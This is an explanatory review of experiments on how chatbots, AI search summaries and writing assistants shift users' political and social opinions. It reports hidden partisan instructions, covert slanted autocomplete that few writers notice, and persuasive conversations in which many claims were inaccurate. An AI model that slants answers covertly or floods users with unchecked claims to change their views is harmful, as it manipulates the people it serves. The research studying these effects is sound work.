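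Each of the 2,004 participants saw one page with a summary at the top, a summary in the middle, or no summary. The summaries used only the listed results, so people who saw no summary could read the same facts. The no-summary group is also the baseline that Shu and colleagues lacked.

On a six-point scale, summaries of the benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than the page alone did, and summaries of the harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the harm summaries significantly changed people's stated intentions or their views on regulation. Their effect was also 0.26 points larger at the top of the page than in the middle. For benefit summaries, the difference between the two positions was too small to distinguish from chance. Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic.

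These effects are larger than the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries, but the framing was also much cruder. A summary that mentions only the benefits of raw milk is less like an ordinary chatbot answer than a default account of a strike is. Some of the pages also contained false claims, which the researchers corrected afterwards.

The median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes, so many people probably skimmed the 12 results. For someone who read only the summary, its claims were new information, even though they also appeared elsewhere on the page. The experiment therefore shows that a one-sided summary can change attitudes even when the other side is a short scroll away, which is the practical worry about AI search. It doesn't show whether attitudes changed because people weighed known facts differently or because they noticed different facts.

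### A conversation about defence spending

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with one of three chatbots. The researchers intended all three to give the same accurate information, but one framed it in favour of lower spending, one framed it in favour of higher spending, and one stayed neutral. Participants rated their preference from 1 (substantially decrease spending) to 8 (substantially increase it) before and after exchanging at least six messages with the bot.

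Support for defence spending fell by 0.44 points on average among people who talked with the "decrease" bot and rose by 0.18 among those who talked with the "increase" bot. It also fell by 0.25 among those who talked with the neutral bot, perhaps because discussing a budget makes people think of other uses for the money. Compared with the neutral bot, the "increase" bot raised support by 0.43 points, while the "decrease" bot lowered it by only 0.19, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the paper's summary, both framed bots shifted support significantly compared with the neutral one, but in the paper's own tests only the "increase" bot's effect was significant.

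The experiment also varied more than framing. The researchers instructed both framed bots to "persuasively convince" the user, so the study closely resembles experiments in which chatbots openly argue a case with facts. They also told both bots to appeal to the same value, fiscal conservatism, so the bots differed mainly in the conclusion they argued for. To support it, the "decrease" bot talked about schools and healthcare, while the "increase" bot talked about jobs and new technology. Some liberals who came to favour higher spending said they had learned about the military's role in infrastructure and innovation. In the weighting model, they had added a consideration, which is persuasion by information.

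Another weakness is that Wise and colleagues excluded 178 of their 514 recruits, more than a third, because of connection errors, too few messages or an unfinished survey. If people who disliked a bot's argument were more likely to give up, the results would overstate how persuasive the bot was. In the history experiment, 402 of 2,410 recruits did not finish, but the researchers checked and found no sign that dropout differed between groups. Wise and colleagues describe their work as exploratory, and it covers only one issue.

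### Did the framing backfire?

Backfire occurs when an attempt at persuasion moves someone in the opposite direction. Wise and colleagues report it among conservatives who talked with the "decrease" bot and liberals who talked with the "increase" bot. They suggest that backfire may be more common when a message clashes with people's values than when it corrects their factual mistakes.

When people answer the same survey question twice, some change their answer, so a few will always appear to have moved the wrong way. What matters is how much more common this is among people who talked with the framed bot than among similar people who talked with the neutral one.

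| Participants | Chatbot | Raised preference | Lowered preference | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 conservatives | Decrease | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| 35 conservatives | Neutral | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| 62 liberals | Increase | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| 68 liberals | Neutral | 13% | 13% | 74% |

Twelve conservatives raised their preferred spending after talking with the "decrease" bot, compared with nine after talking with the neutral one. A difference of three people in groups of 35 could easily arise by chance. More conservatives also lowered their preferred spending with the "decrease" bot than with the neutral one, so the "decrease" bot may simply have moved opinions in both directions.

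The evidence of backfire is weaker still for liberals. Wise and colleagues count 32 of the 62 who talked with the "increase" bot as backfiring, but 32 is the number whose rating did not change. Only seven lowered their rating, a slightly smaller share than with the neutral bot. Some liberals had already chosen the lowest rating and could not go lower. Many argued fiercely with the bot, which is good evidence of resistance, but backfire requires opinions to move away from the bot's position.

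Human messages do sometimes backfire, as the news article about the Los Angeles riots did, but this seems to be unusual. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites earlier research in which corrections of false claims rarely backfired. In the paper's own experiment, 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots restricted to left-leaning or right-leaning news sites and instructed to reflect the matching ideology. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's.

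A political mismatch between the chatbot and the participant weakened the effect only when the chatbot confirmed a true headline that was also politically distant from the participant. People followed the chatbots even when the fact-checks were wrong. Opposing politics therefore protects readers less than the idea of backfire implies.

### Partisan chatbots and a mayor's budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave chatbots a much stronger slant. They assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, without mentioning that it might be biased. They created the slant by adding hidden text to each message, such as an instruction to respond as "a radical left U.S. Democrat" (quoted in Petrova, 2025, *Just a few chats with a biased AI*).

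In the first task, participants gave their views on two obscure topics, asked the chatbot about them and then gave their views again. One was a topic conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. The other was a topic liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife protection law from 1900. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and about 81% of opening questions only asked what the topic was.

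The conservative bot moved Democrats towards the conservative side both on topics that conservatives usually support and on topics that liberals usually support. On the conservative-supported topics, Democrats who used it had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger conservative shift, compared with Democrats who used the neutral bot. The liberal bot moved members of both parties against the conservative-supported topics. It had no detectable effect on the liberal-supported topics, apparently because the neutral bot also moved both parties in the liberal direction. Fisher and colleagues had checked the neutral bot with a political questionnaire, on which it scored in the centre and refused to take a position on 76% of the questions. A bot can therefore appear neutral on a political questionnaire and still change opinions when it explains an unfamiliar topic.

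In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four public services. They proposed a budget, received feedback from the chatbot, discussed it and submitted a final version. The table shows the groups that changed their budgets most, in percentage points of the total.

| Service | Democrats with conservative bot | Republicans with liberal bot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
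| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These are changes from the first budget to the last, so they include any movement that a neutral conversation would also have caused. Only half differed significantly from the changes with the neutral bot: education and veterans among Democrats, and education and public safety among Republicans. The two changes in welfare narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot what it thought of their budget, which may explain why its advice influenced them. The city was also imaginary, so they risked nothing by following the advice.

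In both tasks, people moved towards the views of a bot from the other side, which is evidence against a backfire effect. The obscure topics probably made people easier to persuade. Most people have heard arguments about defence spending for years, so their opinions on it are harder to shift than their opinions on covenant marriage.

Fisher and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4, to label the persuasion techniques and frames in the budget conversations, and had people check 5% of the labels. The partisan bots' techniques did not differ significantly from the neutral bot's. All three relied heavily on repetition, appeals to values and authority, and oversimplified consequences. Their frames clearly differed, though. The conservative bot talked more about security, defence and safety, such as protecting citizens and supporting veterans who had sacrificed for the country. The liberal bot talked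 more about fairness and economic matters, such as investing in education for a more equitable society.

This is the best available description of how a partisan instruction changes what a chatbot emphasises, but it doesn't show that the emphasis changed the budgets. The researchers randomised the instruction, which affected everything the bot wrote, including its facts and direct recommendations. To isolate the effect of the framing, they would have to keep the recommendation fixed and vary only the reasons given for it.

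### Readers who suspect a bias

After the tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had been biased. About 54% of those who had used a partisan bot said it was, and they had shifted about as much as those who didn't. This is weak evidence that awareness fails to protect people, because the researchers didn't assign awareness at random, and people who disagreed with the bot from the start may have been more likely to call it biased. With fewer than 200 people in the partisan conditions, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were slightly less affected, but that comparison has the same limitations.

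Two later experiments randomised suspicion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before it began, participants saw one of four screens:

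- a blank waiting screen;
- a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth";
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party;
- the same partisan warning with true details of donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

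With no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings cut persuasion by 23% and 28%, respectively. The share of people who abandoned their belief entirely was 34% without a warning and 22% with the longer one. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly, and the general notice made no difference.

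In the transcripts, people who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued more, but they were not noticeably more dismissive. Suspicion seems to have led them to counter the chatbot's claims instead of ignoring them. This fits the earlier evidence that people weigh frames consciously.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a nonpartisan warning that chatbots can sound confident without being balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first of two studies, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The researchers instructed both models to change the participant's view, usually by arguing against it.

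Across the two studies, warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. This was a reduction of only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots had not moved people very far. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable additional effect. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, so people seem to have applied the warning to the conversation at hand.

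A general warning therefore worked in one experiment and failed in the other, probably because of the wording. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice described bias as a flaw that developers try to remove, whereas Orchinik and Rand warned that somebody might have set the chatbot up to persuade. People resist more when they think someone is trying to change their mind. The topics may also have mattered, since Orchinik and Rand chose contested political questions and DiGiuseppe and Robison chose beliefs that most economists consider mistaken. Nobody has yet tested both warnings on the same topics.

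Suspicion of chatbots can also leave people misinformed. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot argued for the expert view, so people who received the warnings were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could reduce the influence of its accurate answers as well as its slanted ones.

### Why unnoticed framing escapes this protection

In both warning experiments, the chatbot argued for a conclusion, so participants who had read the warning could recognise the attempt to persuade them within a reply or two and start to object. Disclosing the chatbot's side in advance didn't help, perhaps because its first message would have made that obvious.

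A default summary of the Seattle strike gives a reader much less to object to, because it recommends nothing and contains no false statements. A reader who suspects a slant would have to know what a different writer would have stressed, which the summary doesn't show. A warning might make this reader more doubtful in general, but they still wouldn't know which way to correct for the slant. No experiment has yet combined such a warning with default, unprompted framing, so this is an inference from how the warnings seem to work.

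Evidence from shopping also suggests that people often miss subtle bias. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 people in which some systems only placed promoted products in front of shoppers, while some chatbots actively pushed them. About 11% of people noticed any bias when the products were only placed, compared with 22% when a chatbot pushed them. Among those who noticed bias, most in the placement groups could not identify the promoted products, whereas 80% of those who faced active persuasion could. Political framing may be easier to spot than product placement, but almost half of Fisher and colleagues' participants failed to identify bias in bots with openly partisan instructions.

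The table compares the main experiments. All of them measured opinions only immediately after the reading or conversation, so how long the changes last is unknown.

| Study | Sample | What varied | Outcome | Effect | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | 1,912 | Wikipedia or GPT-4o history summaries (default, liberal, conservative) | Opinions on related issues | 0.14 SD (default), 0.28 SD (liberal) and −0.13 SD (conservative), compared with Wikipedia | None |
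| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 | Search summary of benefits, of harms, or none | Attitude to a health topic | 0.25 SD (benefits) and −0.27 SD (harms), compared with no summary | None |
| Wise and colleagues | 336 | Bot arguing for lower or higher defence spending, or neutral | Spending preference, 1 to 8 | −0.19 points (not significant) and +0.43 points, compared with the neutral bot | None |
| Fisher and colleagues | 299 | Liberal, conservative or neutral bot | Opinions on obscure topics; budget shares | Opinions usually moved towards the bot's side; budget shares changed by up to 6.6 points from first to final version | None |
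| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 | General or partisan bias warning, or none | Agreement with an economic misconception | Partisan warnings cut persuasion by 23% and 28%; general notice had no effect | None |
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 | Warning that chatbots may try to persuade, or none | Political attitudes | Warnings cut attitude change by 48% | None |

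## Writing assistants that favour one side

A writing assistant suggests additions to the user's own text, whereas in the experiments so far people read what a chatbot had written and could disagree with it. When someone typing an email or a post pauses, the assistant shows a possible continuation in grey, which the writer can accept with a keystroke, edit or ignore. If most suggestions favour one side of an issue, the writer may end up arguing for that side under their own name. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on the main experiments, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that "the process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

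### An assistant with a view on social media

This line of research began with Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The assistant offered a suggestion about a second and a half after the writer paused. GPT-3 tended to follow the opinion the writer had already expressed, so the researchers had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

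Independent judges then labelled the opinion in every sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On average, each assistant moved the opinion expressed in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations.

People's own opinions moved less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided, a shift of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 SD the other way. Some people therefore seem to have posted arguments they did not fully adopt.

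Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Among those who already held the view it favoured, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with that view, 30% did, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. These comparisons are approximate because the researchers asked people about their prior views only after they had used the assistant, which had slightly influenced what they recalled.

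Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence "latent persuasion" because a model could favour one opinion without anyone intending it. They deliberately gave their own assistant a strong slant, and judges found that 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. The experiment therefore shows more about what a slanted assistant could do than about what ordinary ones do. The researchers also chose a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views.

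### Harder topics and a fairer comparison

Much of the same team studied the question again in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in some detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

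In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers set up to favour testing. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing and had no assistant. Everyone then gave their opinion of standardised testing, with unrelated questions mixed in to disguise the purpose.

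People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the unaided writers on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), or about an eighth of the scale's range. If opinions on testing had a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the difference would be a little under 0.4 standard deviations, larger than the 2023 effect. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant.

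The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, which the 2023 study had not done. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* reports that the assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and right on the other two topics. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when someone typed "In my view" about the death penalty, the assistant might suggest that the punishment should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

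Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the opinions of people who wrote without it did not change. The effect is therefore not limited to topics on which people have weak views, or to suggestions from one political direction. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their argument.

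Neither study included a neutral assistant, so some of the change could come from writing with any assistant. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because in the 2023 study two assistants that differed only in their slant shifted people's views in opposite directions.

### Warnings before and after

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others immediately after it. Neither reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected that telling people would protect them. With chatbots, by contrast, some warnings reduced persuasion by between a quarter and a half.

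The contrast may be smaller than it looks. The 1,097 participants were split between unaided writers and several groups with the assistant, probably leaving fewer than 300 people in each group. If the shift was about half a point, reducing it by a quarter would change the result by little more than a tenth of a point, which is too small to detect reliably with groups of that size. A reduction of half would have been easier to detect.

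The wording of the warning may also matter, as it seemed to for chatbots, but press accounts of the wording differ. Dolan describes an explicit warning that the tool was biased. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation. Science News describes a disclaimer similar to "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which is much easier to ignore.

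Still, warnings may do less for writers than for people arguing with a chatbot, because writers believe they are already filtering the suggestions. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written with a slanted assistant, while replaying the session on screen. Participants said they felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One had noticed drifting from a neutral position but did not mind, because the text could always be changed back.

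People often don't use that freedom. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write a paragraph on a political issue and then edit an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, pop-up notices, such as a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, had no reliable effect on how often people edited. These were ordinary assistants that hadn't been set up to favour one side, so the results are about how carefully people check such text, not whether it changes their minds.

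### Why writing with an assistant might change a mind

Saving effort may help explain why people accepted the assistant's suggestions in their posts. In the 2023 experiment, the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted more than those of people who took four to six minutes, though the slower writers' posts still shifted by 0.34 SD. But saving effort can't easily explain the survey answers, since agreeing with the assistant there saved no work.

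The assistants saved little time. Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner. Reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved on typing.

Another possibility is that the suggestions work by exposing people to arguments. The list in the 2026 study tested this, and its weaker effect suggests that having the arguments available is not enough. But people read a list once and may skim it, while a suggested sentence appears at the cursor just when they are wondering what to write next. They may therefore have paid more attention to the assistant's arguments, in which case exposure would still be the cause.

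About 30% of the people given the assistant in the first 2026 experiment accepted none of its words, and according to Dolan their opinions shifted too. Because people chose whether to accept suggestions, this group may have differed from the unaided writers from the start, despite random assignment. That difference probably makes the effect look smaller, though. In 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so those who accepted nothing in 2026 were probably less favourable to testing to begin with. If they still ended up closer to the assistant's position than the unaided writers did, merely seeing the suggestions had some effect.

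The interviews suggest how that could happen. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but received suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health. "Ultimately, no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" the participant said. This is emphasis framing, because each suggestion was acceptable on its own but together they changed which considerations the essay covered.

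The session logs show the same pattern on a larger scale. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text that its users produced, including passages they typed themselves. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. This doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the writing, because the assistant continued what people had already typed. Someone who began writing about bullying would get more suggestions about bullying. The difference in topics between users of the two assistants is better evidence, since the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

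Self-persuasion is the explanation that Williams-Ceci and colleagues had in mind when they began. Psychologists have long found that people who write an argument for a position tend to move towards it, but they disagree about why:

- In cognitive dissonance theory, writing something one does not believe is uncomfortable, and changing the belief relieves the discomfort.
- In self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done, including what they have written.
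- In the "biased scanning" account, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still there when the survey asks for an opinion.

The best test of whether arguing for a position changes the writer's own view did not involve AI. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. One group had to write in favour of a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees at their own university. A second group wrote the same kind of essay after being reminded that they could refuse, and a third wrote about something neutral. Writing against their own view moved people towards the policy, compared with writing the neutral essay. But the reminder made no difference (−0.03 SD), although dissonance theory predicts a larger change in people who believe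 they chose to write.

This result favours biased scanning, which doesn't depend on choice. Self-perception also fits less well, since people who had to write an essay have little reason to treat it as evidence of their beliefs. But the result doesn't rule out either rival explanation. Even participants who had to write rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 out of 9 on average, so many of them may have felt they had some choice.

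Lastly, people may take the suggestions as a sign of what others, or experts, think. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of those who agreed with the assistant called it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed with it said it was not knowledgeable. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees began to believe the suggestions because they sounded like the work of someone who had researched the topic. If this trust were the main cause, a warning that the tool was biased should have weakened the effect, but it apparently did not. The evidence is indirect, though, because no experiment has varied where people thought the suggestions came from.

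The existing study designs can therefore rule out effort as the whole explanation for the change in opinions, and they suggest that seeing the arguments isn't enough either. They can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of paying close attention to well-timed arguments. To do that, researchers could show one group a replay of another group's sessions, so that both saw the same suggestions at the same moments but only one group wrote.

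### What happens after the essay

Both studies measured opinions shortly after the task, so nobody knows how long the shifts last or whether they grow with daily use. Conversations with chatbots offer a rough comparison. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that effects on attitudes were much smaller after 5 to 10 months but still detectable. Opinions that people have put into their own words might last longer, or they might fade as soon as the arguments are no longer fresh.

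Writing assistants can also influence the people who read the finished text. Röttger and colleagues showed 7,996 people paragraphs that writers had composed alone and AI-written paragraphs on the same issues. On a 100-point scale, the AI paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the position argued than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.87 points when the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero when it had changed this little.

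The researchers conclude that the distortion itself drives the effect. Another possible explanation is that the AI changed the impression most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, and almost any competent rewrite would have persuaded more people than the original. The researchers' measure of distortion also counts improvements such as clearer and more informative writing.

Assistants can change the position a text takes even when nobody has deliberately biased them, but not always in the same direction. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, AI help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays on whether money leads to happiness were more often neutral when people had relied heavily on a model. One likely reason for the difference is that Röttger and colleagues' assistants always received the writer's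 stance or arguments to work from.

No one has yet measured how much text written with a deliberately one-sided assistant changes its readers' opinions. In the 2023 experiment, 500 judges read more than 9,000 sentences from the posts, but the researchers used them only to label the opinions in the text.

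## Persuasion by content and persuasion by style

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, AI-written paragraphs persuaded readers more than the writers' own versions. The reason could be extra claims, a different choice of claims, or better sentences, and most experiments on slanted chatbots can't separate these explanations either. People persuaded by claims have heard some evidence, and fact-checkers can at least find the false claims. But a chatbot that persuades through wording could pass every fact-check and still steer its users.

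A message's content is its claims and evidence, and its style is how it expresses those claims, including its tone, confidence, length and emotional language. Choosing which claims to include does not fit neatly into either category.

### Information inside frames

The political scientists Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argue in *Can Citizens Be Framed?* that many framing effects are really effects of information. Articles that differ in emphasis usually differ in their facts too, so a typical framing experiment can't show which of the two changed readers' opinions.

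Leeper and Slothuus vary emphasis and information separately. For example, one message about a wind farm might say only that the debate is about jobs, while another adds that the developer has promised 300 permanent jobs. If both messages raise support equally, emphasis is enough, but if only the second raises it, the information was responsible. They conclude that information changes opinions and emphasis alone does not. However, a bare statement of what a debate is about gives people little reason to agree, so it may be a weaker form of emphasis than skilled campaigners use.

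Slothuus's earlier paper, *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, allows a larger role for emphasis. He found that frames work through different psychological processes in different people. Among people with moderate political awareness or weak political values, a frame changed both the weight they gave to considerations and the considerations themselves.

Logically equivalent wordings can convey different information. Someone who calls a report "a quarter finished" probably has different expectations from someone who calls it "three-quarters unfinished", and listeners infer this. Two experiments in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) suggest that such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect, and that blocking them may block the effect. A review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly describes framing effects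 in general as sensible responses to messages that communicate different information.

The inference is less sensible when the speaker is a chatbot. A person's choice of words often reflects what they know or expect, but a model may have copied "illegal immigrants" from the user's own question. A user who takes the term as a sign of how experts see the issue would then be relying on their own wording as evidence.

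### An experiment with eight strategies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, explained their view, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

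The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to present many high-quality facts and evidence. Others called for storytelling, appeals to what other people think, techniques from parliamentary debates, or moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values. The deep canvassing prompt had the model draw out the person's views before arguing. The last prompt described all these strategies and let the model choose.

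The information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points compared with the control group, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive. The next-best strategy beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, although both have good records in research on human persuasion.

The table puts the information prompt beside the other things that the researchers varied.

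| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 in place of a 200-word message by it | 3.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o in place of a 200-word message by it | 2.9 |
| A second model picks the most promising reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Information prompt in place of the basic prompt | 2.3 |
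| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 |

To find out why some conversations persuaded more than others, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The information prompt produced the densest conversations. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others.

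Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The density of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had trained for conversation. The researchers conclude that information is a key source of chatbots' persuasive power.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. The researchers also used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points and contained an average of 22 claims, of which nearly 30% were inaccurate.

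### Did the claims do the persuading?

The experiment gives strong evidence that telling these models to use facts made them more persuasive. The evidence that the number of claims caused the difference is weaker, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. A model told to use facts will probably also write longer replies, sound more certain, cite more sources and ask fewer questions, and any of these changes could have persuaded people.

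The correlation between density and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, or from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. There were only eight prompts, and one was far denser than the rest, at least for the newer GPT-4o, so a line fitted to the data depends heavily on that point. The slope of 0.30 has a tighter interval, from 0.23 to 0.38, so denser prompts did persuade more on average. But it is much less certain how well density alone predicts which strategy will succeed.

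The study's figures also suggest that persuasion depended on more than the number of claims. In one experiment, a second model selected from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims should have added only about 0.35 points. Most of the gain must have come from better claims, better timing, or the way the claims were presented.

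A stream of statistics can persuade people in two ways. They may weigh each figure as evidence, or they may conclude that anyone with so many figures must know the subject. The second reaction is closer to a response to style, since other precise-sounding figures would have had the same effect. It deserves more attention than it has had, because few people can check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat.

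When the researchers told a large open model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests that falsehoods are a byproduct of making many claims, not the reason that doing so persuades people. A model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of accurate ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the senior researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

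But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether truth matters to the listener. A stronger test would compare conversations with equal numbers of claims, nearly all true in one group and mostly false in the other. Researchers would have to correct the falsehoods afterwards.

### The same prompt with newer models

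The information prompt's advantage did not carry over to newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about raising the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and about lower, in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The first experiment compared the exact information prompt used by Hackenburg and colleagues with a plain prompt.

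The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people who took its side, compared with people who had no political conversation. Because these figures are changes in a share of people, readers can't compare them directly with shifts on a 100-point scale.

| Experiment | Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
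| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| | Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| | Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| | Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information prompt had no overall advantage in either experiment. Chen and colleagues say that it helped Claude and Grok and hurt GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT. GPT-4.1's drop of 4.4 points is well outside the margin of error, and GPT-5 dropped further three months later, though that estimate is less precise. The August gains for Claude and Grok were under one point and could easily be due to chance.

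Facts may still have an effect. The plain prompt didn't limit how many facts the models could use, and they used some. In August, the typical chatbot wrote 614 words in a conversation. It persuaded more people than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, which has room for far fewer claims. But the two also differ in almost every other way, including whether the audience can reply.

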